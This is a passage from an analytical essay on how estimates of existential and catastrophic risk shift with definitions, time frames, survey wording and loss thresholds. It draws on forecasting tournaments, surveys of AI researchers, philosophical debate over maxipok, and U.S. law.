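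Historical records offer firmer evidence, but they cover a short time compared with the gaps between such rare events. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4% a year. There is a 67% chance that a hundred years of records would contain no such strike, yet the risk over the next eighty years would be 27%. Records of near misses can help, because asteroids that pass close to the Earth are evidence about how likely a strike is.

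For events with no precedent, researchers often multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to them. Two teams used the same simple model of this kind to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Estimates from different studies may also contradict each other. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites one estimate that puts all natural extinction risk at no more than about one in a billion a year, and another that puts the risk from asteroids and comets alone at up to ten times that. It accepts the inconsistency as a loose approximation.

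Multiplying the median answers to two survey questions may not give the median of the experts' combined estimates. Suppose three experts give the chance of superintelligence this century as 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction as 90%, 50% and 0%. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 0%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues warn that the two methods can give substantially different results.

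Estimates also change as people repeat them. Aird leaves the Stern Review's extinction rate out of the database because the review used it to decide how much weight to give future costs and benefits, not as an estimate of the risk. Aird also notes that the appendix by Beard and colleagues describes the 2008 poll's estimates for individual hazards as having no time frame, and thinks this is probably wrong because the original wording refers to 2100. Anyone who relied on the appendix could not have converted those estimates to another period.

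## How survey and forecast results change with the definition

Several researchers have asked the same people about more than one outcome or period, or have given randomly chosen groups different wordings of one question. Real forecasters can't keep their beliefs as fixed as the invented forecasters above do, and their answers often changed by more than the difference in meaning could explain. Some changed in the wrong direction. Most of these studies took place between 2020 and 2023, so they are better evidence about the effect of wording than about what anyone believes now.

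### A milder outcome

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, debated in teams and forecast the chance of both a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people and human extinction. They included superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years away, and experts in subjects such as AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median forecasts for all causes by 2100. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%.

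How much experts and superforecasters disagree depends on the outcome they are forecasting. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that experts were six times as concerned as superforecasters about extinction but only about twice as concerned about catastrophe.

Changing the outcome also changed which danger came first. Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' medians for 2100 by cause:

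| Cause | Over 10% die within five years | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. If existential risk means extinction, using their catastrophe figures as a rough guide to it would rank the two risks in the wrong order.

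The institute's study of AI risk in April and May 2023 was much smaller, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about several outcomes. The table gives each group's median and two measures of the difference between them.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
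| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of a broader set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The broader set consists of extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a world in which people typically rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts about 60% of people dying as closer together than those about existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts does fall, from 167 to 32, but the gap grows from about 20 to 31 percentage points. The ratio is more useful for judging how differently two people see the world, and the gap for judging how much more one of them would pay to prevent the outcome.

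The study's best-known comparison is between two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (0.12% and 20%) and their forecasts of the broader set of outcomes over 1,000 years (30% and 40%). Both the outcome and the period changed, so it is unclear from these figures which change brought the forecasts closer together. The table's third row, which comes from an appendix, partly separates the two effects. Broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to 4.6, and lengthening the period then cuts it to 1.3. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about an existential catastrophe over 1,000 years, so the effect of lengthening the period alone is unknown.

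The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about some outcomes. They gave a median probability of 4%, against the concerned group's 2%, to a future in which people deliberately use powerful AI to make life miserable without killing half the population, for example through a global surveillance state. They also gave 2.5%, against 1%, to a similar decline caused by misaligned AI, accidents or side effects. This is partly because the outcomes exclude one another, so people who give extinction a higher probability have less left for the others. But the concerned group also gave a much higher probability, 38% against 13.5%, to a future with powerful AI in which people typically rate their lives above 8 out of 10. A single figure for existential risk would not show that this group thought extremes in both directions were more likely.

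### A longer period

The tournament's participants forecast the danger from AI for three dates. These are the medians that Hadshar reports:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die within five years | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
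| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For extinction, the experts' figure was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratios for catastrophe were lower, at 35, 7 and 6, but also fell as the deadline moved later. As in the smaller study, the ratio between the groups' figures was smallest for the milder outcome and the later deadline.

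The two groups also spread the risk differently over time, so the same conversion between periods would not work for both. If we assume a constant yearly risk, the experts' 2050 forecast for extinction implies a 3% risk by 2100, which matches their own forecast for that date. The superforecasters' 2050 forecast implies about 0.08%, less than a quarter of the 0.38% they actually gave.

The ranking of dangers also depended on the period. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050.

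After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so extending the period by a century tripled their estimate. The experts' estimate rose only slightly, from 6% to 7%.

Sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study differed in the same way. For the broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. An eighty-year estimate made in 2023 would end between those dates, in 2103, so it would include most of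 the risk the concerned group expected but leave out most of the risk the sceptics expected.

Adding up published forecasts can also be misleading. The sceptics' three medians total 39.6%, but their median forecast for avoiding every outcome in the set for 1,000 years was 70%, which implies only a 30% chance of at least one. Each sceptic's forecasts may still be consistent, because the median for each question can come from a different person.

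The effect of the period looks different when each person is asked only one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent received one of three wordings at random, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

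| What causes the outcome | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding the deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. Given how widely the answers varied, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the deadline had no effect. AI researchers may have expected nearly all the danger within a century, or they may have had a general sense of how dangerous AI is and reported much the same number whatever the deadline.

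An earlier survey suggests that people pay more attention to the time period when they can compare two. In 2020, researchers asked roughly 75 people who worked on long-term risks from AI to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, using Bostrom's definition. The median was 10% with no deadline and 5% for the next fifty years, and the means were 23% and 12%. These respondents saw both questions and could easily see the difference, while those in the 2023 survey saw only one. The two surveys also differed in whom they asked and how long the period was, so this explanation is only a guess.

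### Answers in the wrong order

The AI researchers' median estimate was 10% that losing control of AI would end or disempower humanity, but only 5% that AI advances in general would. These medians are inconsistent because an event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Losing control is only one way that AI advances could end or disempower humanity, and deliberate misuse is another.

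The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and random assignment alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Grace and colleagues had also found medians of 5% and 10% for the same two wordings in 2022, with about 150 people answering each. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, since the mean rose by only a fifth. Respondents favour round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

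One possible reason is that a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and estimated how likely it was to end in disaster. The answer to that conditional question can legitimately be higher. The survey's design makes it impossible to tell these explanations apart.

Another question in the same survey also produced a reversal. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Because this category is at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, and respondents had to assume the technology would arrive, one would expect a mean above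 16.2%, but it was little more than half that. Respondents may have given the worst outcome less because they also had to assign probabilities to good ones.

Forecasts of when AI will match people were just as sensitive to the definition. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but those asked about every *occupation* gave the same chance by 2116. The questions differed in other ways, but an occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

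The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. They put the chance of AI killing over 60% of people within five years at 32%. Nearly any such event would either cause extinction or leave less than half the 2023 population alive. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about those outcomes separately, the medians were 15.5% in total for three kinds of extinction and 5% for a halving of the population, which add up to only 20.5%. Medians need not add up, and the separate questions counted only AI that exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Still, a reader could take either about 20% or 32% as this group's estimate of the chance that AI kills most of humanity.

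The format of a question can change the answers far more than the definition it uses. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed college graduates and found that one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than another, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, explains that the group with the lower estimates had seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

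Because the examples and the format changed together, it is unclear which mattered more. In comments on the tournament's results, one reader suspected the format, because people usually see odds used for very rare events and percentages for ordinary ones. Another expected the examples to matter more. An institute staff member thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to these effects, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that even a thousandfold effect on superforecasters would completely change the estimates.

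Grace doubts that AI researchers who wrote 5% meant a tiny probability. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. These are good reasons to believe that the respondents did not see the risk as negligible, but they don't show that 5% is more accurate than the answers the same people would have given as odds.

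One of the 2023 sceptics noticed that the question format affected their own forecasts. They had answered a series of questions that split the path to catastrophe into steps, and multiplying those answers gave about a hundredth of their direct estimate. They thought both methods referred to the same outcome, and admitted that they had been "hedging up" partly because they disliked forecasting 0%.

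Some AI researchers objected to the 2023 survey's approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and complained that respondents had to assume for some questions that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

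Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The results also weaken the critics' more specific points. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question about good and bad outcomes, which received the lowest mean, but not to the three wordings about extinction. Van Erven wanted a mechanism, but the wording that came closest to naming one received the highest answers. The critics' doubt that most respondents did a careful analysis is better supported, because people who had done one would probably have given more consistent answers.

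### What respondents thought they were forecasting

Respondents may have different events in mind even when the wording is identical. Grace acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the AI researchers' 5% refers to literal extinction. She included disempowerment in the question to cover cases that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. But some respondents' written comments mentioned risks other than extinction, and she finds that AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Many headlines still reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

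Forecasters can misread even a precise definition. In the 2023 study, much of the change in one sceptic's forecast came from working out what the question covered. The sceptic began with a forecast of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe, and had concentrated on the requirement that a collapse last a million years. They later raised it to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse this century would count if it led to extinction in 2120 or 2220. They then worked out that for annual world output to fall below $1 trillion, at least 85% of people would have to die and the rest would be nearly destitute. This helped persuade them to settle on 0.2%.

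A concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% for a similar reason. They now put more weight on futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out, and gave such a takeover a 10% chance. The study's definition doesn't count that outcome, so their forecast fell even though they were no more confident that humans would keep control. Greenblatt thought the definition excluded most of the takeover risk he expected.

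Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used the vaguest wording. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but each specified a different cause. For too little technical research on AI safety, the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

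After Bensinger published the results, a reader asked how much less "drastically less" was. Bensinger answered that losing one galaxy would be too small a share of the future to count, but losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The reader thought people who care about the long-term future might treat 90% of the possible value as practically a success. Another reader pointed out that Ord's threshold was much higher, so a 10% loss would not be existential by his definition. Bensinger then reread Bostrom and decided that his own threshold was lower than Bostrom's as well. He was glad he had left his threshold out of the survey, since respondents had probably used something closer to Ord's.

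He also argued that the threshold made little difference, because people who expect AI to go badly usually expect to lose nearly everything. If a failure would destroy 98% of the future's value, it counts whether the threshold is 10%, 50% or 90%. This is a reasonable defence for respondents who thought that way, but not all of them did. One respondent who answered 20% to both questions found the wording confusing, because it could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been far better. They would have given a lower number for the first and a higher one for the second, so their 20% is a compromise between the two estimates.

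The word "disempowerment" caused the same difficulty in a more recent survey. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees, mostly leaders in AI safety and related fields, for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

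The respondents' comments show that they were not all forecasting the same thing. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive, and did not count replacement by deliberately chosen successors. A third would not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human had disappeared. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

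The end date matters much less than these differences. At a constant yearly risk, a 25% chance before 2100 becomes about 27% over eighty years. Counting any loss of control, rather than extinction alone, could change the first respondent's answer far more.

### The same people or different people

Each group in the tournament forecast both extinction and catastrophe, so the difference between the two forecasts can't come from differences in who answered. That makes it good evidence that the choice of outcome matters. For the same reason, the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are good evidence that the length of the period matters. However, people who see several questions together may adjust their answers to make them consistent. For example, somebody who has just put extinction at 3% knows that the chance of a catastrophe has to be higher.

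Random assignment avoids this problem, and in a large survey it makes the groups similar enough to compare. It can reveal reversals like the one about losing control, which respondents might have corrected if they had seen both wordings. But it shows only how wording affects a group's answers, not which individuals would have answered differently.

Comparing separately recruited groups mixes the effect of the definition with the effect of who answered. The median was 5% among AI researchers in 2023 and 25% at the 2026 meeting, but the questions and the respondents both differed, so the gap does not show that concern rose fivefold. The researchers estimated the risk from AI alone, with no deadline, and most of them did not specialise in safety. The people at the meeting estimated the risk from all causes before 2100, and most had already decided that existential risk deserved their attention.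 One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and had given them influential memos to read. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

Surveys that use nearly the same wording can still be hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40% to 60% band, while the researchers' mean was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to several things, including an audience that had chosen to attend, answers in bands instead of exact numbers, an added remark about "unimpeded" AI development, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. It isn't possible to calculate how much each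 of these contributed.

The 2020 and 2021 surveys of people working on AI risk show how a few respondents can affect the results. The 2020 survey included misuse of AI, so its question was in one respect broader than Bensinger's 2021 question about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, yet its median was 10% and his was 30%. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who gave an affiliation worked at his own institute, where the mean answer to that question was 80%. The institute's share in the 2020 survey was about 2%. Respondents to the 2020 survey also had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

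Selection also affected the tournament's groups. According to one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reported that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement pays unusual attention to existential risk. The experts' higher forecasts may therefore reflect who signed up and stayed, as well as what experts know.

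Later events have not shown whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate of extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. This is a reason to distrust the 2022 forecasts of how soon AI would become powerful. Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

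None of these studies isolated the effect of the loss threshold, α. One reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking AI safety researchers for the chance of losing at least 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 99% of the future's value. Some might give nearly the same answer for every threshold, which would support Bensinger's view that the threshold hardly matters, while others' answers might vary widely. The reader warned against asking the same people all five questions at once, because each answer would influence the next. With enough respondents, researchers could assign the thresholds at random.

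## Whether a single threshold is worth estimating

The choice of loss threshold matters little if almost every likely future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth nothing. The chance of falling below the threshold is 10% wherever it is set between those two values. Suppose instead that the future's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The chance of falling below the threshold is then 50% if it is set at half of the maximum, and 10% if it is set at a tenth. The higher threshold would also put futures worth 49 and 51 in different categories, despite their similar value.

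Bostrom acknowledged this limit in a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. He wrote that the concept is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many futures are roughly equally plausible and their value varies continuously.

He has also suggested a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi argue against this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026. They call the two-group picture *Dichotomy*. In their strict version, the future's value almost certainly lies near either zero or some very high level, and nothing people do can move it anywhere else.

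### A safer but worse future

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the problem with a case they call "Strong World Government". In it, small terrorist groups can use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance that one does so this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

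They split the effect of any action into two parts:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the action in question, and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it.
- ΔEV_x is the amount by which x raises the expected value of the future above the baseline.
- P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding an existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline.
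- K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future with the action and with the baseline, assuming no existential catastrophe happens.

The first term, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making a future without catastrophe better or worse.

If terrorism is the only existential risk, P_b is 0.99 and P_x is 1. The future loses 5% of its value, so K_x is 0.95K_b. The existential impact is a gain of 1% of K_b and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5%, so the government lowers expected value by 4% of K_b. But an estimate of existential risk would fall from 1% to zero, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% or 90%. Anyone who judged the plan by that estimate alone would support it.

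The plan is bad only because of the sizes of the two effects. If the chance of extinction without the government were above 5%, forming the government would be the better choice despite the same loss of value. People can argue about whether a policy lowers the risk from terrorism, but it would be much harder for them to agree that it makes the whole future 5% worse.

The formula also assigns zero value to every future that follows an existential catastrophe. That is reasonable for extinction, but a catastrophe that barely met a 50% threshold could leave nearly half of the future's value, and a world of permanent torture would have negative value. Making a permanent tyranny less cruel would change neither of the formula's two terms, so a complete account would need a third term for how bad the catastrophes are.

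### Reasons to expect two groups

Dichotomy would rule out a future that is 5% worse than the best, so *Beyond Existential Risk* examines several arguments for it. One is that good civilisations converge, so a society that achieves even 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieves 90%, much as an object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or crashes. Bostrom similarly suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best track over time.

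MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator. He might discover what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because they could change his mind. Less extreme societies could also misunderstand what is good, put their own interests first, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on their values.

A more careful version of the convergence argument relies on how people spend great wealth. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 1,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit they spend on themselves adds less than the one before, and beyond 1,000 units it adds less than a unit spent on doing good. With a budget of 1,000 they would spend everything on themselves, but with a million they would give away 99.9%. If future people are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good might determine how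 they use most of the universe.

However, some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to own as many galaxies as possible. Competition can have the same effect. One person who wants to be the richest may stop once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Even people who spend nearly everything on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as filling space with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

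Dichotomy might also hold if value has an upper limit that is easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy and free lives on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it. Few people would trade a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a world is close to the limit, most futures in which humanity survives and does reasonably well would have nearly the same value.

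A limit on value supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the present world is still far below it. Under the same theory, today's choices can depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have lived, since their welfare affects how close the universe already is to the limit. If the universe already contains a great many lives, anything people on Earth do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost a straight line, so people should act much as they would if value had no limit.

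A limit on how good the future can be also does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. Even when vast numbers of beings are in agony, ten times as many seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then range from slightly to enormously bad, with no reason to cluster. Humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. If utopia in one system is nearly as good as possible, but misery in all of them is 10^22 times as bad as misery in one, even a minuscule chance of such widespread misery makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

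The last argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the most valuable possible product "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If the best uses are more than a thousand times as valuable as other worthwhile uses on average, a future without valorium is worth almost nothing by comparison.

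The evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the stimulus, and pleasure may too. MacAskill and Assadi also compare ten guaranteed years as good as the best moments of your life with a gamble that gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten neutral years. If the best possible experience were over a thousand times better, the gamble would have the higher expected value, but it doesn't seem clearly preferable.

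None of this evidence is strong, because evolution did not shape people to be as happy as possible, and other minds might be far happier. The relevant question is how future people are likely to use resources, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about that. The fact that nearly all *possible* uses of matter are worthless doesn't answer it, since car manufacturers reliably make cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of metal are not cars.

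### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some might produce it. The future could then have any value from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much space the groups that produce it control. MacAskill and Assadi think the first division of space could last indefinitely, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack.

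In an invented example, there is a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, in which case groups with good values would control 30% of all resources. Resources controlled by other groups are worth nothing, as are futures with a catastrophe, so K_b, the value of a future without one, is 30% of the best possible value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds 0.3% of the best possible value (0.01 × 30%). Raising the good groups' share from 30% to 31% adds 0.9% (0.9 × 1%), three times as much, without changing existential risk.

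Division could also make futures more alike. If thousands of groups chose their values independently, good and bad regions would add up to roughly the same total value in every future. The most important question would then be whether humanity survives long enough to divide space. But groups from one civilisation would probably share some of its values and mistakes, and people today might influence those.

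MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody can be sure Dichotomy is true. If one plausible theory puts all futures near 0 or 100 and another spreads them evenly, their average includes many futures in between. This would matter less if far more were at stake under Dichotomy. Someone might give 90% credence to a view that the best use of resources is ten times as good as ordinary uses, and 9% to a view that it is a thousand times as good. The second view contributes ten times as much to the expected ratio (90 against 9), so it seems to deserve most of the attention.

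However, the same reasoning favours ever more extreme views. A view with 0.9% credence and a ratio of 100,000 contributes 900 to the expected ratio, and a still less likely view could contribute more. The expected ratio may have no finite value, so relying on it is a poor way to defend Dichotomy. It also requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do that or whether it is possible.

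A weaker form of Dichotomy is easier to defend, and one critic of MacAskill and Assadi finds it more intuitive. It applies only to lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and move humanity away from the best outcomes. The critic suggests that *most* of these leave a future less than 10% as good as it would have been without any lock-in. If so, these would count as existential catastrophes even with α at 90%, and an estimate of existential risk would include most of the lock-ins people should worry about. A universe split evenly between good and worthless civilisations would be an exception.

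The critic also objects that one wrong answer does not refute maxipok, because it is a rule of thumb. Refuting it would require showing that some other rule gives better answers in practice. Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on, since governments that want very different futures can still agree not to end the world. The weaker form of Dichotomy depends on how common futures of intermediate value are among the likely ones, and MacAskill and Assadi's examples show only that such futures are possible.

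Another defence of the threshold is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. But if even dictatorships eventually fade, the outcome to estimate is the end of civilisation, not existential catastrophe in the broad sense. MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise that everything else fades, because advanced AI could enforce laws indefinitely by copying itself and checking that its goals had not changed. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

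They propose that people concerned with the long-term future should work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This threshold is far lower, and it includes chances to make the future better. It may be a good way to choose what to work on, but it would be of little use in a forecast, because the chance of at least one grand challenge in eighty years is probably close to 100% if decisions about AI, space and the rights of digital minds all qualify.

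### Whose values set the threshold

MacAskill and Assadi complain that a threshold ignores differences in value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions of existential risk involve value judgements at all. They argue that the field's main definitions come from a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three views:

- transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human biology;
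- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being;
- strong longtermism, which in some situations gives priority to effects on the far future.

Few people hold all three. In a survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% were consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. Many people would find it strange that Bostrom's definition puts nuclear extinction in the same worst-case category as a billion years in which people live sustainably and equitably without major technological progress.

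Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then spend a long period, the "Long Reflection", deciding what kind of future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell whether they have protected humanity's potential before they know what it is. People may disagree, for example, about whether slowing technology or speeding it up threatens that potential. They also think that leaving the term undefined can hide an author's values, whereas Bostrom's explicit commitments are at least easy to identify and reject.

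They suggest studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from two ethical questions: how bad extinction would be, and which forms of society are good or bad. This would prevent the mistake, which the media have made repeatedly, of reporting Ord's one in six as a risk of extinction.

Greaves defends the broad concept because she finds extinction too narrow. She would keep a value-based definition and use it to identify the events that matter most, such as a lock-in involving AI. Researchers could then study those events in less value-laden terms. Cremer and Kemp want something fairly similar. They accept that risk analysis always involves some values, and suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

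Their objection is strongest against estimates that count a comfortable world without technological progress as a catastrophe. It is weaker against estimates that count a miserable permanent tyranny, which hardly anyone would choose. Leaving tyranny out would not make an estimate neutral, because counting extinction but not tyranny also reflects a view about what matters.

### Definitions without value judgements

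A purely descriptive definition contains no words such as "desirable" or "value". Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen possible advantages in this. Scientists in some fields discourage explicit value judgements and might discuss existential risk more readily without them. People with different values can also agree on which events count under a descriptive definition and argue about how bad those events are, whereas an evaluative definition has them agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about which events qualify.

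Greaves sees no clear advantage in either kind of disagreement. But the first is much more convenient for forecasters, because they can work on the same question without settling their moral differences.

A descriptive definition can miss important cases. Anyone who replaces "a large loss of value" with a list of events has to rely on their own beliefs about which events cause such losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's limits on population and output are descriptive, and Greenblatt objected to them because he expected most AI catastrophes to look different. Greaves describes the choice as a trade-off, because extra conditions make a definition more informative but less simple and less widely applicable.

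U.S. law uses a descriptive definition. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ...". The Act has a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A permanent world dictatorship that kept everyone alive would therefore not be an existential risk under U.S. law, but it could well be a global catastrophic risk.

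Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on both kinds of risk every ten years, starting within a year of the Act. Each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and the same estimates for the most worrying individual threats where feasible and credible. It must also say whether the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly over the next decade.

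The department turned to a research centre run by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each where feasible. It notes that people disagree about who counts as humanity, and so about what extinction means.

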